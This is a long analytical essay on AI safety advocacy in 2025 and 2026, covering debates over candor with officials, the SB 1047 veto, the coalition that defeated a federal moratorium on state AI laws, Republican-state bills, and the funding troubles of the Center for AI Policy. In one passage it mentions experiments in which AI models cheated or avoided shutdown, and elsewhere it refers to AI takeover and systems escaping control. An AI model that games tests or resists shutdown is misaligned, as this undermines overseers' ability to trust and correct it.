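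Soares and a critic in the discussion also wanted partly different things from a bill. The critic asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors surely would not have. Soares replied that he had wanted a differently designed bill, not the same one with more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory might be hindsight. If he remembered correctly, the veto is little evidence against his advice, because he had never promised that a candid bill would pass. He also thought the actual bill had done some harm by suggesting that annual safety reports could largely deal with the problem. The critic thought it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of what was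 needed.

*SB 1047*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten based on accounts from the bill's supporters, offers the influence of Newsom's donors as a third explanation for his veto. It singles out the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The post has no direct evidence that Conway or anyone else changed Newsom's mind. It is more persuasive about the effect of diluting the bill. Supporters had already made large concessions, but by its account the big companies ignored them and kept predicting disaster for California. In a poll that both sides had helped to word, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%.

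The post also notes that after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had just given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so its defeat should have lifted AI stocks more than the market if it threatened to devastate the industry. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors did not expect the bill to cost these firms much. If so, making the bill slightly cheaper would have given its opponents little reason to relent. If donors did decide the matter, plainer talk about extinction would probably not have saved the bill either.

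### When candor helps

Some readers accepted only part of Soares's advice. One agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns but was "not convinced that you should always be sharing" them. An adviser whom officials invite to discuss chip smuggling can reasonably keep to that subject. Soares's complaint applies better to an adviser who meets the same officials for years without ever mentioning superintelligence.

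*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* originally told people to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that this can go wrong when the audience does not find the concerns obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and may feel less free to ask questions. He preferred to state his concerns plainly while signaling which were harder to accept. In his experience, people are more easily persuaded that AI is "a huge deal" than that an AI might want to take their stuff. Soares said he had not meant that anyone should fake certainty, and later changed the wording.

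He had in mind advocates who argue among themselves about whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or over 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, they may convey only their uncertainty, although they all agree that the situation is reckless. Another commenter answered that the difference matters for policy, because to someone who puts the risk at 25%, a badly designed attempt to stop AI could make many possible futures worse. Candor would not require that person to call for a pause, and they could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without explaining what kind of stop they meant.

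As the endorsements came in, the SB 1047 drafter partly conceded the point, saying the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of the Overton window. But the drafter added that courage working in 2025 did not show it would have worked in 2023. A commenter who had co-written a policy report, mostly in 2023, agreed. The commenter said the report's authors had met fierce resistance behind the scenes to words such as "extinction" and even "AGI", and that pushing harder then would have been counterproductive. By 2025, the commenter said, entire government offices took AGI seriously.

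Soares disputed this history. He had begun meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their reception was a large part of why he proposed the book. The critic who had challenged him over SB 1047 thought the Overton window had moved almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. Soares thought blunt advocates had helped move it, along with experiments in which models cheated or avoided shutdown. Caution in 2023 did little harm if the critic is right, because advances in AI would soon shift opinion anyway, but if Soares is right, the cautious advisers benefited from a change they had left to others.

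### The charge of complicity

A mild request can do harm if it persuades an official that mild measures are enough. Critics of accommodation call this complicity. When they accuse people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them, they often call it "safetywashing", meaning that safety work makes a dangerous project look responsible. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who compared the AI industry to Exxon and complained that some advocates still regard certain AI companies as "good guys". In the discussion of Soares's essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further, arguing that a decade of friendly contact with developers had failed and that advocates should morally stigmatize everyone who works at these companies, including their safety staff.

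Some of those people answered him. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that he worked there precisely because he took the risk seriously, and that radicals often hurt their own causes. An Anthropic employee who helps make models more capable thought that this work reduced the risk of human extinction on balance, but put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake" at around 25%. That statement is candid by Soares's standard and closely resembles one of the examples he approved of. But being candid does not refute the charge, since someone can be open about taking part in something that others consider indefensible.

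Insiders can also point to results. Transformer credits safety researchers at the labs with winning significant computing power for alignment research, and advocates in government with helping to shape Biden's executive order, the UK institute and the EU's AI Act. But Trump revoked the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. It is also hard to know what the labs would have done without their safety staff. Miller's argument assumes they would have built much the same systems with less respectability, while insiders assume they would have built more dangerous ones.

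In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin makes a more specific charge about what companies tell governments. He claims that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public, but that the company's lobbyists differ little from OpenAI's on existential risk when they meet officials. He offers no record of those meetings and tells readers to ask the officials.

In a 2026 exchange, Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, drew on public statements to accuse Anthropic of an "egregious candor gap". He wanted to judge the company by its average statement, weighted by prominence. In his best example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and suggested that policymakers work on nearer risks first, as a kind of practice. This is almost exactly the reasoning behind accommodation. Bensinger found the word "distant"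 indefensible from someone who expected very powerful AI so soon. He also criticized Open Philanthropy for its early support of OpenAI, its ties to Anthropic and what he saw as a culture of caginess around it.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended both organizations. Amodei had said publicly that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Alexander thought neither organization called the situation hopeless because neither believed it was. He also worried that MIRI's allies would use any support they gained for "knifing other safety advocates". Bensinger answered that giving a number when asked in an on-stage interview was very different from warning the public. The distinction is reasonable, although Bensinger had not measured Anthropic's average statement either.

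Critics can also misjudge what other people believe. Bensinger apologized for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy. He had also concluded from the philosopher William MacAskill's short review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book that MacAskill was not very worried about AI. Shlegeris told him that MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5% and considered that far too high a risk. A person with that view can write more calmly than Soares without hiding anything. Still, MacAskill conceded in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that many readers would not know his broader views and might have missed his alarm. He was happy to add that the current situation was "f-ing crazy".

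### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser who fears loss of control over AI can meet 100 officials once each. If the adviser gives a mild message, 80 officials listen and 40 of them agree to support a modest measure, such as voluntary testing. If the message is candid, only 30 listen and six of them agree to support a binding limit on dangerous development. The adviser then has to decide whether six supporters of the limit are worth more than 40 supporters of the modest measure.

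| Invented figures | Mild message | Candid message |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who listen | 80 | 30 |
| Officials who support the measure | 40 (modest measure) | 6 (binding limit) |
| Total value if a modest supporter is worth 5% of a binding one | 2 | 6 |
| Total value if a modest supporter is worth 30% of a binding one | 12 | 6 |

The two messages are equally effective if a supporter of the modest measure is worth 15% as much as a supporter won by the candid message, because 40 × 0.15 = 6. The mild message does better if the figure is higher. If officials are more receptive than advisers think, and 60 of them listen to the candid message, it wins 12 supporters and the break-even point rises to 30%. A candid adviser can also ask for the modest measure as a fallback, as Soares's polite senator speech allows. If 9 more of the original 30 listeners agree to that, the break-even point is about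 19%.

The result therefore depends most on how much the modest measure would do against the danger the adviser fears. People who defend small steps think its value is well above zero, because testing and reporting will produce evidence that makes stronger rules possible. The complicity charge implies that its value is zero or negative, because the small step reassures officials and gives companies cover. In that case the mild message does worse than the candid one even if every official listens to it. Soares's dinner and endorsements are mainly evidence of how many officials will listen to a candid message, as are ControlAI's later results with British legislators, which Gabriel Alfour used in an essay making a similar case.

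## The alliance with populist conservatives over state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

When Soares published his essay in June 2025, the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Safety advocates saw those laws as their most likely source of binding rules. They needed allies to defeat the moratorium, because Republicans controlled Congress and many of them associated AI safety with the Biden years. The advocates defeated it together with populist conservatives, most of whom opposed it for other reasons.

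### From a think tank to the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium in 2024. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked technology executives at a hearing whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI was not sure what that meant, but said that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Days later, House Republicans added such a moratorium to the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's main tax and spending bill. *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the moratorium forbade states and localities to enforce any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. That covered rules on hiring software as well as on the most advanced models.

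A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, so Republicans would not need Democratic votes. But under the Senate's Byrd Rule, every part of such a bill must mainly concern the budget, and even Republican senator John Cornyn doubted that the ban would qualify. So the Senate version, which Cruz's Commerce Committee released on 5 June, would deny states that broke the ban access to a $500 million fund, which may have come out of rural broadband grants.

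The House had passed its version on 22 May with little debate about the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it, and threatened to vote against the bill if the ban stayed in.

### What the partners objected to

The opponents shared a target but had very different complaints:

- Populists close to Trump disliked the companies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called the ban "AI amnesty" on Bannon's *War Room* show. Davis accused "AI oligarchs" of stealing copyrighted work, harming children and silencing conservatives. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the first Republicans in the Senate to fight the ban, later blamed pressure for preemption on "big tech and Silicon Valley", according to The Washington Stand.
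- Republican state officials defended their own powers. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote that they supported Trump's budget bill and "American AI dominance", but not a clause that took away their power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, feared for a child-protection law that Texas had just passed, since its legislature would not meet again for two years.
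- Child-safety groups wanted states to keep acting against sexual deepfakes, unsafe AI companions and the collection of children's data.
- Unions and civil rights groups wanted to keep state rules on AI in hiring, housing and health care. The Service Employees International Union, the teachers' union AFT and National Nurses United all signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress whose first signatory was the advocacy group Demand Progress.

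Religious conservatives are harder to summarize. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a letter in which Christian ministers urged the White House to be cautious but wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly". Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that advocates caution, thought the central issue for the right was the belief that God gave humans a special place on Earth. Allen's objection at least concerns superintelligence, while many AI companies would endorse what the ministers asked for.

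Greene came closest to sharing the safety advocates' fear. She argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, she refused to vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. But she also made an argument about federalism, and her colleagues took up that one instead.

Safety groups mostly adopted their partners' arguments. Encode, the youth organization that had co-sponsored SB 1047, signed the Demand Progress letter, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan group that lobbies for AI safeguards. The letter discusses discrimination and harm to children at length and mentions biological weapons once, at the end of a list. ARI also helped run a petition that more than 60,000 people signed. In Common Sense Media's release *More than 60,000 Americans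 Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025), ARI's president, Brad Carson, defended transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. The release also reported that more than four in five voters agreed, in response to a question worded strongly in the campaign's favor, that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

### The compromise that lasted a day

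Republicans had 53 senators and Democrats 47, so opponents needed four Republicans to remove the ban. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky were already against it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been its most outspoken Republican critic, but on 29 June she reached a deal with Cruz. Under the deal, the ban would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of creators' voices and likenesses. Politico reported that she agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

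The exemptions protected only state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies would probably argue that many did. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research institute, published an analysis showing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, ARI warned that the loophole affected "even the ELVIS Act", a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations.

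Nguyen reconstructs what happened next in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday, told him the compromise was worse than the original, and asked for the first hour of his show. By Davis's count, 3,000 listeners contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. Bannon promised Blackburn his audience's support if she withdrew, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that Cruz's provision was "not acceptable". An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the ban, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor.

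Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and the Democrats gave the opposition 50 votes, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, made it 51. Trump said nothing, and at about 4 a.m. on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and Cruz himself voted against it. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. The moratorium apparently had enough votes to pass on Monday morning, and once a few senators had changed sides, the others had little reason to go on record defending it.

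### How much the safety groups contributed

Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Jason Van Beek, head of government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, largely agreed, saying the reversal happened as the two men described it on Bannon's show. His account is more believable because his organization had an obvious reason to claim some credit, though it also had a reason to flatter new allies. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

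Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described a larger role for itself. Its *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA* says ARI helped organize more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and helped gather over 25,000 petitions. But Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* credits Demand Progress with organizing over 140 civil society groups, and the two lists probably overlap a good deal. Most unions, consumer groups and governors had their own reasons to object, and many would surely have done so even if no AI safety group had existed.

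LawAI's analysis is the contribution that partners were least likely to have made themselves. It came out within hours of the deal, and on Monday other groups passed it to Senate leaders. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also spotted the catch-all clause, so someone would have found it without LawAI, though perhaps not before the Senate's imminent vote. Bannon and Davis complained on Monday of a "semi-truck sized" loophole, which is close to LawAI's point, but Nguyen does not report whether they had read the analysis.

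Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* said that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI, LawAI and others, but called the result more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety. It argued that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports this. She accepted a five-year ban on state rules for advanced models while she believed that children and musicians would still be protected, and withdrew her support when she learned that they might not be. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a LessWrong forum post, criticized her for focusing on "the wrong threats", but agreed with her that a Congress unable to regulate AI should not stop others from doing so.

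The safety groups therefore probably made a difference on the last day by giving a legal argument to people who could move votes, though they had not persuaded those people to care about catastrophic risk.

### The defense bill and the December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress always passes. This time Trump endorsed the idea. The opposition was at least as broad as in the summer. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the opponents, along with Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, and faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers also sent letters, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from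 NDAA*.

On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and said Republican leaders were looking for another. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, the coalition survived because its opponents had twice proposed to remove state laws without a meaningful federal standard in return, which every partner could reject. The Great American AI Act became a harder test in June 2026 because it gave some partners what they wanted.

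On 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. The order could not cancel those laws, so it relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make states that had them ineligible for some broadband funding. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how far its existing power to police deception overrode state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

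By June 2026 the Justice Department was the only agency to have met its deadline, according to a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation. In April the department's task force had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The state attorney general agreed the same day to suspend enforcement, and Colorado's legislators began replacing the law with a narrower one. This was a defeat for state regulation, but it mattered less to people who mainly fear catastrophe, because the law concerned bias and not the most powerful models.

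The order's exemption for child safety mattered more to them. It addressed the complaint that had brought Blackburn, Paxton and the children's groups into the coalition, but it did not protect state rules on advanced models.

### Bills in Republican states

Encode and the Secure AI Project tried to use the alliance to pass new laws. The Secure AI Project is a nonprofit led by Nick Beckstead, who spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Early in 2026 the two groups backed similar bills by Republican legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. Each bill would have required large AI companies to publish safety plans. The Utah and Tennessee bills would also have required plans for protecting children, which made those bills easier to explain to conservative voters.

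Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, introduced HB 286, a modest bill to require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans and to give whistleblowers legal protection. PYMNTS reported that the bill capped penalties at $1 million and passed committee unanimously. The two groups' endorsements, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, focused on families, social media and harms that had already happened. On the House floor, Fiefia spoke about Adam, a teenager who, he said, had killed himself after using a chatbot that its maker had rushed to market.

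On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Republican leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" but did not specify any objectionable clauses. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, publicly objected to the interference, as KUER reported in *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The House majority leader still moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. Compact's *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States* pointed out that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had defended the December order as a way to fight "woke" rules in Democratic states, yet the order's first major target was a conservative state.

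In Nebraska, the coalition supported LB 1083, which legislators postponed indefinitely on 17 April. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, had testified for the bill alongside Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Nobody testified against it, and the committee approved it 7 to 0, according to the Nebraska Legislature. Around the time they postponed it, legislators passed a separate law on the safety of conversational AI by 49 votes to none.

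Tennessee is the clearest example of how the two halves of such a bill could be separated. On 24 March its sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, told colleagues about families whom chatbots had harmed. On 7 April he said on the Senate floor that the White House had called that morning, and he offered an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* described the amendment as removing the rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

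StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* reported that somewhat more of the bill remained. According to the article, it still dealt with catastrophic risk but defined the term more narrowly, covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and called for public summaries instead of fuller disclosures. Other changes strengthened protections for minors. Doris told a state advisory council that the bill now incorporated White House feedback and fell within the administration's exemptions because it concerned child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies built their models.

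A group that had come to Tennessee to pass a law the White House disliked was thus defending a version the White House had edited. This accommodation still did not produce a law. The Tennessee House passed the amended bill 92 to 1 on 16 April, but BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate version as dead on 24 April.

The White House had financial leverage even though the Commerce Department had not published its list. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri, proposed a bill that would have made owners and operators responsible for harm their AI systems caused. He said two Republican colleagues stalled it because they feared losing broadband funds. Mitchell puts the sum at stake at almost $90 million, while MultiState puts it at $900 million. Nicola called the threat offensive and said it made him want to "push back even harder", but he was also writing the eleventh version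 of his bill to meet the administration's objections.

### The charge of left-wing backing

After the 2025 vote, Cruz said that "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) made a detailed case of this kind against Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had said in 2023 that most of its money came from philanthropies of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and several of its employees had worked for Democrats or left-leaning groups. Beckstead's former employer, Open Philanthropy, belongs to the network of Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its own donors.

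The newspaper also described the groups' methods. Both hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state by mid-March. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced HB 286, commissioned a poll in Utah and sent the results to voters in mass text messages. In Tennessee the groups campaigned as "Tennesseans for AI Safety", although they are based in Washington and San Francisco.

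Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with policymakers in both parties. The Secure AI Project said it supports both Republican and Democratic legislators, and that much of the interest comes from elected officials who approach it. It also said the public overwhelmingly wants guardrails in every state where it works.

The financial and personal ties are well documented, but they do not show that the groups are a front for the Democratic Party. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, which eight Democratic members of Congress opposed and a Democratic governor vetoed. Hiring lobbyists shortly before a friendly legislator introduces a bill is ordinary, and so are campaign donations, though a $10,000 check at that moment was bound to look bad. No one needed California money to bring the Nebraska Catholic Conference to a hearing. The Secure AI Project's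 silence about its donors is harder to defend, because the group campaigns for corporate transparency while asking Republican voters to take its own independence on trust.

### What the alliance won

The alliance stopped two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws, and states kept legislating. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) found that six months after the December order, states were legislating more and more, with narrower bills on chatbots and children, AI in the workplace and preventing catastrophes. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

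All three are Democratic states. On catastrophic risk, the conservatives mainly helped by keeping states free to pass laws that many of those same conservatives would have voted against. Even that help may have mattered less than it appears, since the Senate's moratorium relied on withholding money, and a rich state such as California might have given up its share and regulated anyway. In Republican states, the argument from children's safety protected the parts of bills about children, which the White House could concede while removing the rest.

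Some of the conservatives moved closer to the safety advocates' central concern, and Bannon signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Blackburn, however, published a draft federal law in March 2026 that would override conflicting state laws. Her stated aim was "to solve the patchwork of state laws". The draft, called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, also included strict safeguards for children.

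## What philanthropists chose to fund, 2025 and 2026

Campaigns in Congress and the state legislatures depend on donations, and very few people decide where most AI safety money goes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. In early 2025, several of the main funders declined to support the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress openly about catastrophic risk. CAIP closed for lack of money, and its former staff argued that funders were neglecting political work.

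### What the Center for AI Policy tried to do

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It wanted Congress to pass "strong AI safety legislation", meaning laws that would make companies less likely to build or release extremely dangerous systems. Green-Lowe, its executive director, described the group's model bill in a public fundraising appeal in May 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to undergo private audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a release if it found an audit inadequate. Developers would also be liable for catastrophes, wholesalers would have to report large sales of AI chips, and the government could intervene immediately if a system was escaping human control.

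CAIP proposed mandatory audits rather than a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staffers responded to talk of a ban or pause with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but responded to the audit proposal by inviting CAIP back to meet more senior colleagues and suggest edits to bills. This is some evidence against Soares's view that officials are ready for a blunter message, at least when the message includes a demand to stop. But Green-Lowe was defending his own strategy, and he did not say how many offices had heard each request.

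CAIP had about six employees on average and ten at most. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, ran 20 events and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft legislation, including edits to give a safety office more power. None of those bills passed, though that Congress passed very few bills overall. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help synthetic DNA sellers check who their customers are.

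The effect of this work is hard to judge. Green-Lowe conceded that almost any group can get a meeting or two with a junior aide, but said that CAIP regularly met legislative directors and committee counsels, who sometimes asked it for advice. He would not publicly name the offices that had accepted its edits, because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders could not verify the most impressive results. CAIP's staff had been building relationships for a critical moment that had not yet come, and one former employee later wrote that they "don't really know" whether the work made a difference.

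### Why it closed

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's salary for a year took about one. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 in reserve, enough to last until the end of May.

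Open Philanthropy (which renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the donation platform Manifund all turned CAIP down. So did MIRI, whose president would soon accuse Washington advocates of cowardice. MIRI is not mainly a grantmaker and may have had little money to spare, but a preference for quiet methods is unlikely to explain every refusal.

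Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation, telling CAIP that its impact did not clear the "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy organizations. It thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas but said a standard nonprofit could have developed them. It also doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had nearly the opposite worry, that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable software and AI that kills everyone, and might give up its honesty to gain influence. CAIP's director pointed him to three recent articles in which the group had written openly about existential risk.

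Former staff admitted that CAIP had made serious mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Co-founder Thomas Larsen left within a year, after finding political change harder than he had expected. The former employee who wrote about CAIP's impact at first believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee gave more weight to CAIP's own errors, which makes the rest of the account more credible.

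CAIP's director also objected to how funders made decisions. Some funders published general criteria, but none gave CAIP a score or a benchmark, so it never learned how many meetings, edits or press mentions they expected for $2 million. He had previously refereed grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants earned points under a written scheme. One fund manager told him, wrongly, that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria; several ordinary foundations publish scoring sheets. Another grantmaker objected more convincingly that groups would book hundreds of low-quality meetings to raise their scores.

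A third once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. He later decided that these estimates were too difficult to make, and he was probably right, because nobody knows how much a conversation with a staffer changes the risk of extinction. Even so, CAIP would have learned earlier that its lobbying record was the problem if funders had published a simpler standard.

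### Two estimates of the imbalance

CAIP's director argued that the field had far too many researchers relative to advocates. He went through organizations' websites and LinkedIn pages in 2025 and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance. That is about 3.6 researchers per advocate, which he usually rounded down to three.

His count excluded technical researchers, most professors, government employees and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. It also excluded British institutes whose work bears on US policy. Including some of these people would have raised the ratio of researchers to advocates. But he also left out CAIP's own ten employees, because they would soon need other jobs, and counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. He sorted people largely by job title, sometimes on a snap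 judgment, and did not publish the list. Some researchers also brief officials, so he assumed that they spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it, which still left almost three researchers per advocate.

The ratio of research to advocacy doesn't establish the right balance between them. CAIP's director compared researchers to surveyors, saying that one surveyor greatly helps 1,000 builders but is nearly useless to two. The comparison holds only if advocates already know which policies to pursue. He thought they did, and CAIP estimated that strict rules for frontier developers would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. A funder who doubts that current proposals would prevent a catastrophe has more reason to keep funding research.

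The former employee's estimate concerns money and is much rougher. Public grant records suggested that less than 2% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying 501(c)(4) groups do. Many grants are unpublished and individual gifts seldom appear in these records, so the former employee adjusted the figure upward and gave a range of 1% to 15%, with 90% confidence. Somebody familiar with the funding suggested 2.5% as a best guess, which became the basis for the claim that advocacy receives "less than 3%".

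An estimated 2.5% of $800 million in total annual spending is $20 million. But the writer thought the total could be between $400 million and $2 billion. Combining the extremes of that range and the range for lobbying's share gives $4 million to $300 million. The estimate also excludes broader advocacy, such as giving reports to officials and informing the public. It supports the claim that lobbying received a small share, but hardly a figure as precise as "less than 3%".

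### Why funders were cautious

Lobbying can do lasting damage in a way that a weak research paper usually cannot. It may tie AI safety to one political party or lead to a flawed law. Congress has historically averaged less than one full repeal of a law per two-year term, so such a law could last a long time. Some funders also feared that weaker groups would use up officials' time and keep out better ones.

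Former CAIP staff replied that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and that CAIP had deliberately built relationships with both parties. They said a bill could include an expiry date. They also thought that meetings made officials more interested in AI, citing Representative Bill Foster, who visited CAIP's exhibition of AI risks and later attended other AI safety events. The point about expiry dates is good, but one congressman is weak evidence that meetings increase interest. CAIP's own director estimated that the average staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year on AI, which makes the worry about crowding out seem reasonable.

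Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, had a more general reason to favor inside work. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies and controls on chip exports. But he also called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risks, and wanted people who expected extinction to argue for their view "loudly and repeatedly". He thought public argument might be necessary but would not be enough on its own.

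His examples are real achievements, but several depended on goodwill. If political will is the main thing missing, it is fair to ask why more money did not go to people trying to create it. Muehlhauser would probably answer that public argument has limited effect while the evidence about the risks is unclear and AI failures have killed few people.

Funders' politics limited some of their choices. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of Coefficient's money. It had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, as lukeprog confirmed around the time of Trump's election. He said other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available for such work, and that promising projects were scarcer than money. Oliver Habryka, who later launched the grant platform Lightcone Commons, disagreed. He believed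 that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance would discourage people from starting conservative groups.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors, more than double the previous amount. Its total across all causes was about $1 billion, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), so other donors supplied roughly a fifth. This weakens Habryka's argument for later years, although the total includes global health and does not show how much reached conservative policy groups.

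Critics also suspected a conflict of interest. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal pointed out that many big funders invest in AI companies or have close ties to people who do, and suggested that this makes them less willing to pay for work that would slow AI down. The commenter was not confident that this explained CAIP's trouble, and named as a counterexample Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded CAIP and other groups that want to slow AI development. Like CAIP's staff, Gabriel Alfour in Britain had complaints about funders.

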